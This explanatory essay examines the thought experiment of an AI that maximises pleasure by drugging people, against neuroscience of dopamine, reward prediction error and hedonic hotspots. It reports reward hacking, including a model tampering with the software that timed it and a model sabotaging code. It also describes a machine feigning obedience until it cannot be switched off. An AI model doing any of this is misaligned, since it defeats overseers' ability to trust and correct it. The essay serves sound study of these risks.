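# Pleasure, Reward and Preference in the Brain, and Whether Maximising Pleasure Would Mean Drugging People

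## The prediction that a pleasure-maximising machine would drug everyone

The claim that a machine built to maximise human pleasure would end up drugging everyone is a common example in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. In the example, designers give a very capable machine the single goal of making the total of human pleasure as large as possible. They expect better medicine, good company and fewer dull jobs, but the machine finds that chemicals or electrodes produce more pleasure and applies them to everyone, willing or not. People usually use the example to show that a goal that sounds kind can have a cruel solution. The example also contains claims about what pleasure is, what produces it in the brain and how it relates to what people want. Neuroscientists have tested several of these claims in the laboratory.

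Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gave a memorable version of the example in "Moral Machines", a 2012 article for *The New Yorker*. He wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, and popular writers long called it the pleasure chemical. Marcus mentioned the drip only in passing. His article was mainly about self-driving cars and robot soldiers, as the forum post *"Moral Machines" article in the New Yorker links to SI paper* pointed out at the time. The phrase stuck partly because a critic, Loosemore (2014), borrowed it for the title of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which argues that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would not mistake forced treatment for benevolence.

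### From genies to electrodes

Stories about wishes granted too literally go back at least to King Midas. A 2014 reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 12*, traces such stories about artificial minds back to at least 1947, citing "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to keep people from harm let them do almost nothing.

An early version centred on pleasure comes from SL4, a mailing list where enthusiasts discussed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training such a machine to make people happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected that a machine that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (June 2006) defended a version of the proposal with several safeguards. The machine would recognise human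 emotions as accurately as any person. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so killing miserable people would never improve the overall score. It would combine people's happiness by something like an average, so it would gain nothing by merely changing the number of people, and it would weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness.

Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber, thought the whole scheme would fail because the machine would find the pleasure centres in human brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction, and that nobody would recognise a person with permanently activated pleasure centres as satisfied with life. In his view, satisfied people are active, love someone and have meaningful work. A machine that understood emotions as humans do would recognise this too, he argued, and would keep relearning it as people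 changed.

Powell did not accept the answer. When Hibbard asked why the machine would do something that people plainly would not want, Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard finally argued that what people say is part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take a refusal seriously as a sign of unhappiness. By this point the two were arguing less about brains than about consent. In Powell's view, a happiness-maximiser would have no reason to respect a refusal that it could make disappear by flipping a switch.

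The source of Marcus's drip is probably *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), since his article linked to it. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ask the reader to imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one moral theory across the universe. The genie has two dangerous properties. Its *superpower* lets it reach a goal by efficient methods that nobody expected, and its *literalness* makes it follow the goal exactly as specified, without the common sense that a human listener would add.

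What such a genie would do depends on how somebody has specified pleasure, and Muehlhauser and Helm describe the brain more carefully than the image of the drip does. In one version, they take pleasure to be a "gloss" that small brain sites called hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. The sensation itself is a pattern of neural activity, and it is not pleasant until further activity adds the gloss. A machine that maximised the gloss might use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply it to every sensation. They compare this outcome with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences its user would enjoy. Or the machine might restructure people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground carried the maximum gloss. In another version, the goal counts anything that functions as a reward signal, whether in the brain's dopamine system or in a computer.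 Instead of drugging people, the machine would then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal at the highest number it can, and human beings would have no part in the outcome.

They then consider a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. They argue that because the brain's dopamine system implements desire, the machine could satisfy people more by rewiring them to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building a utopia around their current desires. In a later introductory text, which Loosemore quotes, Muehlhauser describes the rewired people as being in jars.

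The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its designers would hate. John Danaher's summary of the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) goes through several attempts to fix the goal. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine can paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. If the designers then forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the designers ask for happiness instead, it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres and keep everyone in a permanent loop of bliss.

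Bostrom accepts that a machine this clever would know what its designers meant, but it wouldn't necessarily have that as its goal. A machine whose goal is happiness would use its knowledge of their intentions only where that was useful, for instance to seem obedient until nobody could switch it off. He also explains that designers could specify happiness this badly because programming languages have no built-in term for it. They would have to define it in terms a computer can handle, and a measurable brain signal is a tempting choice.

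These tricks are called *wireheading*, which means raising a reward or pleasure signal directly instead of bringing about what normally causes it. Writers use the term both for people with electrodes in their heads and for a machine that seizes the signal used in its own training. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the machine that wireheads itself because it has no model of itself, so it cannot protect or improve its own hardware and may never become superintelligent. They discuss a machine with goals about the state of the world. The machine in the drip scenario also has such goals, and it wireheads people while leaving its own signal alone.

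### What a dopamine drip would do

Brain cells, or neurons, pass most of their signals across narrow gaps. The sending cell releases a chemical called a *neurotransmitter* into the gap. The chemical attaches to *receptors*, proteins on the receiving cell that respond to particular molecules, and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Transporters then pull the chemical back into the cell that released it, or enzymes break it down.

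Dopamine is one of these neurotransmitters. Neurons convert tyrosine, an amino acid found in food, into L-DOPA and then into dopamine. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes two families of dopamine receptor, one of which excites the receiving neuron while the other inhibits it. One dopamine pathway helps to control movement, another regulates the hormone that starts milk production, and others reach regions involved in pursuing rewards and in fear. Dopamine's psychological effect therefore depends on where it arrives and which receptors it binds to there.

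An *opioid* is any substance that acts on the opioid receptors and so affects pain, pleasure and breathing. The body makes some opioids itself, such as endorphins. Morphine, heroin and fentanyl are opioids that people take as drugs.

Hospitals use dopamine drips to treat shock, in which the circulation fails to supply the organs. The usual starting rate is 2 to 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, according to Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for the injection, revised in 2023. At the lowest rates, dopamine widens blood vessels in the kidneys, the gut and the heart. Between 5 and 10 micrograms it makes the heart beat faster and harder, and above 10 it narrows blood vessels and raises blood pressure. The drug starts working within five minutes, and half of it leaves the bloodstream in under two. Doctors use it less than they once did and often prefer other drugs for shock,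 according to *The Impact of Inotropes and Vasopressors on Cerebral Oxygenation*, a 2024 review.

Very little of this dopamine reaches the brain. The cells that line the brain's blood vessels form a tight seal, the *blood-brain barrier*, and Pfizer states that infused dopamine does not cross it "to a significant extent". People on Marcus's drip would have pounding hearts and high blood pressure. The listed adverse reactions include nausea, headache and anxiety, but not euphoria. Long or high-dose infusions have caused gangrene in the fingers and toes.

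A literal dopamine drip wouldn't work, but this is a minor error in a magazine article, and the machine Marcus had in mind could easily replace the drip. It could give people L-DOPA, which does cross the blood-brain barrier and which the brain converts into dopamine. Doctors use L-DOPA to treat Parkinson's disease, because patients have too little dopamine in a region that controls movement. The machine could also use one of the many addictive drugs that make neurons release more dopamine, or it could use an electrode instead of a drug.

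The assumption that more dopamine would mean more pleasure is harder to replace. StatPearls notes that L-DOPA relieves the movement symptoms of Parkinson's but can cause impulse-control disorders, which it associates with addiction. It is not obvious that a drug that makes people more likely to act on urges also increases their enjoyment of anything.

### Four things that go by the name of pleasure

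People who describe the scenario in terms of "pleasure" or "reward" conflate four things that can occur without one another. *Liking* is the pleasure response a person or animal has at the moment of receiving something. *Wanting*, which researchers also call incentive salience, is how strongly a cue or an object motivates pursuit, and it depends on dopamine. *Reward*, in reinforcement learning, is the number a learning agent receives after each step, which its training uses to change its behaviour. A *considered preference* is what a person would choose for their life and the world if they were informed and had reflected on it.

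In an example from Muehlhauser and Helm, Mary desires to eat cake but also wishes that she didn't desire it. The pull she feels in front of the bakery is wanting. If she gives in, her enjoyment of the taste is liking. Her wish to be rid of the desire is closer to a considered preference, at least if she would still hold it after some thought. Reward has no exact counterpart in the example, though whatever makes her more likely to stop at the same bakery next week plays a similar role. A machine designed to maximise "what Mary's brain finds rewarding" would have to target one of these, and what it did to her would depend on which one.

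### The argument, step by step

Marcus and Bostrom tell the scenario as an illustration and do not lay it out as a formal argument. One way to reconstruct the reasoning behind the dopamine version is this:

1. The machine maximises human pleasure and has no other goal.
2. Pleasure is the brain's reward signal.
3. That signal is what human preferences rest on.
4. Drugs or electrodes raise the signal further than anything else does.
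5. Nothing in the machine's goal protects consent.

So the machine drugs people, or wires them up, by force.

There is also an unstated condition, that the machine can get its way. Marcus covers it with "all-powerful" and Muehlhauser and Helm with "superpower".

Premise 1 is a stipulation, and premise 5 nearly follows from it. If only pleasure counts, a refusal matters only for its effect on pleasure. Powell made this objection to Hibbard in 2006. Premises 2, 3 and 4, by contrast, are empirical claims about brains and people, so they could be false.

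The separation of wanting from liking challenges these premises. Muehlhauser himself had written in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) that dopamine is necessary for wanting but not for liking. If that is right, premise 2 fails for any reward signal that consists of dopamine, since a machine could maximise the signal and make people pursue things frantically without enjoying them more. The evidence for premise 4 also becomes ambiguous, because when an animal works hard for a drug or a pulse of current, this shows that it wants the reward but not that it likes it. Premise 3 is weakened if people can want or even like something and still prefer, on reflection, to live without it. That premise makes the drugged world look like a grotesque fulfilment of human wishes, when the machine may only have raised a signal that people never cared about for its own sake.

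The separation does not affect premises 1 and 5, and it still allows a shorter argument that does not depend on dopamine. If some drug, electrode or operation could raise liking itself further than any ordinary life can and keep it there, a machine that maximises pleasure and gives no independent weight to consent would have a reason to use it on everyone. This holds whatever the brain's reward signal turns out to be and whatever people would prefer. Muehlhauser and Helm's version with hedonic hotspots already has this form. The only claim the argument needs about the brain is that such a means exists or that a capable enough machine could invent it.

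## What reward means in reinforcement learning, and whether agents pursue it

Step 2 of the argument above is that pleasure is the brain's reward signal. "Reward signal" is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. Researchers in that field distinguish between the reward an agent receives, the reward it expects, and the difference between the two. A drug could raise one of these without raising the others, so step 2 has to equate pleasure with one of them in particular.

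### Reward, value and prediction error

An agent, which may be an animal or a program, is always in some *state*, which is its situation as far as it can detect it. It takes an *action*, ends up in a new state and receives a reward, written r. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates these terms with a rat looking for food in a maze. The state is whatever the rat can sense at its current position, the actions are the ways it can go, and the food is the reward. A wrong turn may have no bad effect until many steps later, when the rat runs into a dead end. By then it has taken many actions, and it can't tell from r alone which of them was the mistake.

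The agent therefore has to learn to look ahead. The *return* from any point is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r(now) + γ r(one step later) + γ² r(two steps later) + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away adds about 0.73 to the return. An agent cannot know the return in advance, but it can learn to estimate the return to expect from each state. This estimate is the state's value, V. A rat with accurate values can choose well at a junction, even with no food in sight, by heading for the neighbouring position with the highest V.

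To correct its values only at the end of the maze, the rat would have to remember every step it had taken. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, avoids this by comparing successive estimates as the agent goes along. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is what the agent expected, and r + γV(next) is what it has reason to expect one step later, when it knows a little more. If the two match, δ is zero and the agent has nothing to learn. If they differ, the agent corrects its earlier estimate:

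V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α is the share of the error that the agent corrects at once.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Let α be 0.5 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. The animal at first expects nothing from the light, so the light's value is 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises by half that, to 0.5. Over the next two trials it rises to 0.75 and then 0.875, closing half the remaining gap to 1 each time.

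| Trial | Value of the light at the start | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The reward r is 1 each time the juice arrives, but the error δ at the juice shrinks because the animal increasingly expects it. A new error appears at the light, because the animal can't predict the light and seeing it raises the reward it expects. If no juice came on trial 4, δ at the moment it was due would be 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

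### Why dopamine looks like the error and not the reward

Recordings by Schultz and colleagues from single dopamine neurons in monkeys follow the same pattern. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a little fruit juice as a reward. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fell below their normal firing rate just when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between.

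If these neurons carried r, they would have responded to the juice as strongly at the end of training as at the beginning, since the juice was the same. They would not have responded to the light, which is not a reward, and a missing drop of juice would not have changed their firing. Their actual responses fit δ in all three cases. In Schultz and colleagues' model, r is one of the inputs to the dopamine neurons, so some other part of the brain has to supply it.

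Later experiments tested the idea more strictly. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward during learning*, found that the neurons responded to juice again if it came at an unexpected time. Another test uses an effect called *blocking*. A rat first learns that a light predicts food, and then a sound is added to the light and followed by the same food. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound. In the formula, δ is zero because the light already predicts the food fully, so there is no error to learn from. Consistent with this, the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a blocked cue appears on its own, dopamine neurons' firing does not dip if no reward arrives, and they fire if one does.

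Dopamine could still accompany the prediction error without causing any learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* by artificially activating dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment, at the moment the animals received the reward they expected. The animals then learned about the added cue, as they normally would only if the reward were surprising.

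The match isn't perfect. In the monkey experiments, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons showed any given response, and they fired in the same way for a morsel of apple as for juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an agent learning only from such a signal might approach food when it was thirsty. Results in people also fit the theory only partly. *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value of Conscious Experience* (Kishida and Sands, 2021) describes measurements of dopamine release in people playing a stock-market game. When players had invested nearly everything, dopamine rose after better-than-expected results and fell after worse ones, as the theory predicts. When they had bet less, the response shrank or reversed. The proposed explanation is that dopamine release also depended on what a different bet would have earned.

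### The dispute over prediction error

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account altogether, at least for the brain region where the evidence for it was strongest. They propose that animals mainly learn backwards. An animal that has just received something important can search its memory for what came before, instead of predicting what will follow everything it perceives. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The theory is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". Because its simulations reproduce most of the classic findings, including blocking, Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests that should give different results under the two accounts. They ran them in mice while measuring dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure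 deep in the front of the brain.

In the simplest test, which used no cue, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response grew over successive drops in every mouse. If dopamine carried δ, the response should have been largest for the earliest drops and declined a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the researchers could rule out that the response grew because the mice were slowly learning that sugar is good.

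Several other results fit the standard theory just as poorly. When the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the cue did not shrink, as it should have if the mice were discounting delayed rewards. After the rewards stopped, the cue still triggered dopamine release long after the mice had stopped licking. And in a sequence of two cues followed by a reward, mice learned about the first cue even when the researchers suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue onwards. In the standard theory the first cue gets its value from the second, so this suppression should have prevented the learning.

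Defenders of prediction error can always reply that the formula's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states, and that some unusual division might fit the data. Jeong and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but complain that such freedom makes the theory impossible to refute.

Qian and colleagues replied more specifically with an experiment, which *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* summarises and disputes. They added extra rewards to a task in which a cue already predicted reward. The original association weakened more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when they had their own cue. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure* argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, in which case a second cue would protect the first one's association under the backward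 theory too. Supporters of backward learning also cite the finding in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that mice learn more from each trial when rewards are further apart, so fitting more trials into the same period doesn't teach them more.

The prediction-error account has the longer record, but the results of Jeong and colleagues are hard to dismiss as noise, and the dispute is still open. It matters less to the drip scenario than one might expect, because on both accounts dopamine is part of how an animal learns about rewards, not the reward itself.

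### What maximising the reward signal could mean

Suppose a machine's designers tell it to maximise the reward signal in people's brains. If they mean r, summed over a lifetime, the machine has to find out what acts as reward in the brain and supply a lot of it. If they mean V, the machine could raise it by making people expect wonderful things that never happen. It would have to keep deceiving them, because each disappointment would lower V again.

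Maximising δ is stranger still, because the error disappears once a person has learned what to expect. Even excellent juice soon produces no error if the supply is steady. To hold δ at 0.5 on every trial of the light-and-juice example, the machine would have to give juice worth 0.5, then 0.75, then 1, then 1.25, and so on for ever. If dopamine carries δ, a machine that maximised dopamine by giving real rewards would have to keep increasing them in this way, so it would look for another way to raise dopamine.

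Drugs might offer one, but their effect depends on which term they change. A drug that adds to r has the same effect as better juice. If it makes each drop worth 2, the value of the light rises from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. The animal's estimate is now higher and accurate, and its prediction error returns to zero.

A drug that acts on δ directly has a different effect, which the neuroscientist David Redish worked out in 2004. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, starts from the fact that cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by chemical means, whether or not the animal saw the dose coming. If dopamine is the error signal, then the drug creates an error that no amount of learning can remove. Leaving aside his treatment of delays, the formula becomes

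δ = max[ r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D ]

where D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes. The second term in the brackets ensures that δ never falls below D. In his main simulations the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. With the learning rate of 0.5 used above, the value of the situation leading to the drug would climb quickly to about 1. It would then rise by 0.0125 with every further dose, without limit. After another 80 doses it would be near 2, although the drug would be no more rewarding than it was at the start.

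An agent that chooses by value would become more and more likely to take the drug, even when a larger natural reward was available. Redish says that δ is "not equivalent to pleasure", and he compares value to wanting rather than liking. So a machine that used such a drug to raise δ or value could report enormous success while the people in its care received no more reward than before.

Simulations of the model reproduced two facts about addiction. People and animals offered cocaine choose it less often when the alternative is better, and higher prices reduce drug use, though by less than they reduce the pursuit of natural rewards. The model also implies that an experienced animal should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and another at the drug, whereas an expected natural reward produces a burst only at the cue. Redish cites an experiment in which rats trained to associate a signal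 with cocaine had both bursts. Tests in humans have been "more equivocal", according to the review *Disordered gambling*.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit, since the brain adapts to drugs. He reran the model with the effect of dopamine weakening by 1 per cent with each dose. All the values then stayed finite, and most of the other results still held.

Redish's model predicts that blocking should not occur with cocaine. Because cocaine always produces a positive prediction error in the model, an animal should learn about an added cue even when an earlier cue already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found instead that the earlier cue stopped animals from learning about the new one, much as it would have with food. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that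 a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested another prediction. Because δ can never fall below D in Redish's formula, an animal should be unable to lower its estimate of a drug's value after receiving less than it expected, but their rats did lower it.

These results count heavily against the simple version of the model, in which an error from cocaine can never be cancelled. But *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still describes a persistently positive prediction error as a leading explanation of why drug cues trigger craving. In *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction*, Keiflin and Janak (2015) judged that experiments supported a causal role for dopamine errors in learning about natural rewards, but that nobody had yet explicitly tested that role in addiction. Whatever the right account of cocaine turns out to be, adding to r is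 mathematically different from adding to δ, and an instruction to "maximise the reward signal" doesn't specify which one to increase.

### Whether an agent trained by reward seeks reward

Reward changes a simple reinforcement learner's behaviour during training, but the learner doesn't consult it when choosing what to do. It does what earned reward in the past. Many versions of the drip story assume instead that anything trained by reward must want as much reward as it can get, so people ought to welcome the electrode and a machine ought to seize its own reward counter as soon as it can. *You misunderstand wireheading*, an informal and undated blog post, calls this assumption a mistake about the mathematics. It argues that people who have never had an electrode in their brains feel no pull towards one because they too do what earned reward in the past. Its author expects that anyone who tried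 one would want to stay attached to it for life.

That argument holds for only some agents. A robot that brings juice to hospital patients might receive a reward of 1 for each delivery. A loose wire hangs beside its charging point, and touching the wire sets the reward to a million.

Suppose first that the robot acts from habit. Training has strengthened carrying juice, because that is what it was doing when rewards arrived. It has never touched the wire, so it has no tendency to touch it, however large the reward would be. But if it brushes against the wire by accident, the reward will strongly reinforce touching it, and the robot may never deliver juice again.

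A robot that plans could go for the wire without the accident. If it predicts the reward each course of action will bring and picks the one with the most, it will go for the wire as soon as it understands what the wire does.

But a planner can have a goal other than reward. A robot whose goal is for patients to have juice can understand the wire and still leave it alone, because touching it wouldn't bring anyone a drink. It might even tape the wire up, because an accidental touch could retrain it to no longer have that goal. The pleasure-maximiser is this kind of planner, since its goal concerns human brains and not its own reward. Showing that trained agents don't seek reward would cast doubt on whether rewarding a machine for human pleasure makes human pleasure its goal, but it therefore wouldn't make the pleasure-maximiser safe.

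*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, makes the best-known case for doubting that agents pursue reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that what an agent ends up caring about depends on which computations those were. An agent might come to value reward for its own sake, but that would need separate evidence, because it doesn't follow from how the agent was trained. A capable agent that cared about something else could foresee how triggering its own reward directly would affect its goals, and avoid it for that reason.

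Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The agent that maximises reward uses the box to feed itself the highest reward. An agent with a goal also uses the box if it judges from its inputs whether it has reached the goal. An agent that seeks knowledge has no such reason to rely on the box, because inputs it has written itself contain no new information about the world.

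The two works are mostly compatible. Ring and Orseau define their agent as a planner that maximises future reward and ask what it would do, whereas Turner asks whether training produces such a planner. Ring and Orseau's result still points to a risk with the juice robot. If its real goal is for its camera to show patients with juice, a photograph of them taped over the lens will satisfy that goal.

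The serious objection to Turner is that training may favour reward-seekers as agents become more capable. An agent that understands where its rewards come from can earn them in situations where old habits fail, so training would tend to strengthen that understanding and the agent's use of it. In a related argument, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) claims that an advanced agent that learns from reward has to form hypotheses about what produces it. The agent's past fits equally well with reward coming from people being pleased with its work and with reward coming from a certain number reaching its memory, so it has reason to test which is true. The paper's conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent plans over the long term and is willing to experiment. Turner's argument is strongest where those assumptions fail,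 as they do for a system that acts mainly on trained habits.

Evidence from language models trained with reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether agents pursue reward. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the software that measured its speed. Asked about such behaviour, the model acknowledged that users would not want it. It may have been pursuing a high score, but a trained habit of satisfying whatever checks its work would look much the same. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and then also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code. When the training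 prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Cheating earned reward in both cases, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. This favours Turner's view of how training works, though it doesn't rule out that some models learn to seek reward.

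## Liking: the brain's pleasure signal and how it is measured

The shorter form of the drip argument requires only a way to raise liking beyond its ordinary limits and keep it there. To find out whether one exists, researchers must measure liking, and most of their experiments have used rats, which can't describe what they feel.

The amount a rat eats is a poor guide to how much it likes the food. It might eat more because the food tastes better to it, or because it is more strongly drawn to food that tastes the same as before. Researchers therefore put a taste straight into the rat's mouth, so that it has nothing to seek or choose, and watch how its face and paws move.

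### The taste reactivity test

Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, trace this method to studies of human infants in the early 1970s. Other researchers soon adapted it for rats. A thin tube delivers liquid into the rat's mouth, typically one millilitre over a minute, while a camera films the rat from below. Observers who don't know which treatment the rat has had go through the video slowly and count its movements.

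| Reaction | Movements | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rhythmic or sideways tongue protrusions, licking the paws | Sugar |
| Disgust | Gaping, shaking the head, flailing the forelimbs, rubbing the chin on the floor, wiping the face | Bitter quinine |
| Neutral | Ordinary mouth movements, letting the liquid drip out | Water |

Mice, horses, chimpanzees, orangutans and human infants share many of these reactions.

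The movements a taste produces change with the animal's condition, so they are not fixed responses to particular chemicals. Hungry rats show more liking reactions to sugar than rats that have eaten their fill. A rat normally gapes at a 3 per cent salt solution, which is nearly as salty as seawater, but shows liking reactions to it when its body is short of salt. If researchers pair a sweet taste with an injection that causes nausea, the rat later gapes at that taste. Very different tastes can also produce the same reactions. Rats respond to weak salt water much as they do to sugar, and prefer both to plain water. For Castro and colleagues, this is the main reason to think that the movements track how pleasant a taste is and not just what it is.

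Facial reactions can also change when the animal's behaviour towards food does not. After damage to the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, rats that are short of salt no longer seek it out or swallow more of it than usual when it is put in their mouths. But their facial reactions to it still switch from disgust to liking.

### Whether the reactions are felt

A reflex need not be felt, and the brainstem can produce these movements by itself. Rats still respond to sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons cut the connections between the brainstem and the rest of the brain, but their responses no longer change with hunger and they can't learn to dislike a taste. In an intact animal, the higher parts of the brain evidently control these responses. This makes the responses more than a simple reflex, but it doesn't show that the animal feels anything.

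The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for mapping the brain circuits behind fear in rats, makes this objection. He holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that what people say about their feelings is the best evidence of it. In his view, animals and infants may react without feeling, and science can't determine whether they feel anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, so it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals. He also rejects LeDoux's definition of emotion, and uses "liking", in quotation marks, for a brain reaction that can occur with or without a conscious feeling.

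Berridge's evidence that people can have such unfelt reactions includes an experiment in which participants saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. But thirsty participants who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who saw neutral ones, and offered to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. In another experiment, cocaine users chose infusions of the drug over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to notice any effect. These results are better evidence of unfelt wanting than of unfelt liking, because they concern what people chose, consumed or would pay for.

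If liking can occur without being felt, as Berridge holds, a rat's tongue movements can measure liking well without showing whether the rat is enjoying itself. A pleasure-maximiser whose designers defined pleasure by facial reactions could therefore succeed with bodies whose higher brain regions no longer worked, much as Bostrom's smile-maximiser succeeds by paralysing faces. If the designers instead defined pleasure as something felt, the rat experiments would be only indirect evidence of how to increase it.

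### A cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens

A *hedonic hotspot* is a small brain site where a particular chemical stimulation increases liking reactions. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie would act on sites like these. In 2005, researchers at the University of Michigan mapped one in the medial shell, part of the nucleus accumbens. Earlier work had shown that morphine injected into the medial shell increased rats' liking reactions to sugar, but not whether all of the shell had this effect or only part of it.

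The researchers implanted fine tubes in the brains of 50 rats. The tubes ended at points spread throughout the medial shell in 44 rats and just outside the accumbens in the other six. The researchers used the tubes to inject DAMGO, a synthetic opioid that activates mu receptors, the main type morphine acts on. Rats received a low dose (0.01 micrograms on each side of the brain), a higher one (0.1 micrograms) and plain salt water on different days. Fifteen minutes after an injection, the rats tasted sugar water, and ten minutes later they tasted quinine. On other days, the rats received the same injections and then spent an hour with a dish of ordinary rat food.

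DAMGO increased liking reactions to sugar only within a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, towards the front and top of the medial shell. There, the lower dose more than doubled the number of liking reactions compared with salt water, and the higher dose roughly tripled it. In most of the rest of the shell, the drug did not change liking reactions. About a millimetre behind the hotspot was a "cold spot" where the higher dose pushed liking reactions below their normal level. DAMGO also reduced disgust at quinine most strongly in this rear area, so opioids there may dampen both pleasant and unpleasant reactions.

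DAMGO injections at nearly every site in the medial shell, except for a strip at the very front, made the rats eat more, and often made them spend at least four times as long eating. Rats injected in the cold spot ate far more than usual, even though DAMGO injections there reduced their liking for sugar. The comparison isn't perfect, because the eating test used ordinary food and the reaction test used sugar. Still, a machine that judged people's pleasure by how much they ate could increase their appetite while reducing their enjoyment.

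The map depends on the drug staying close to where it was injected. To check this, the researchers injected other rats and stained their brains for Fos, a protein that neurons make when they become active. Activity rose no further than about half a millimetre from the injection point, so the borders of the hotspot are probably accurate to within that distance.

Besides mu, there are two other main types of opioid receptor, delta and kappa. According to *opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell*, stimulating either of them in the hotspot also increases liking. Stimulating any of the three in the cold spot roughly halves liking. The same opioid can therefore make sugar more or less pleasant depending on which cubic millimetre it reaches, and a drug that arrives through the bloodstream reaches both spots.

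### Hotspots elsewhere in the brain

The accumbens hotspot can increase liking, but ordinary liking doesn't seem to require the hotspot's opioid signals. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, injected naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into the hotspot in rats. Naloxone alone did not change the rats' reactions to sugar, but it stopped anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes, from increasing those reactions.

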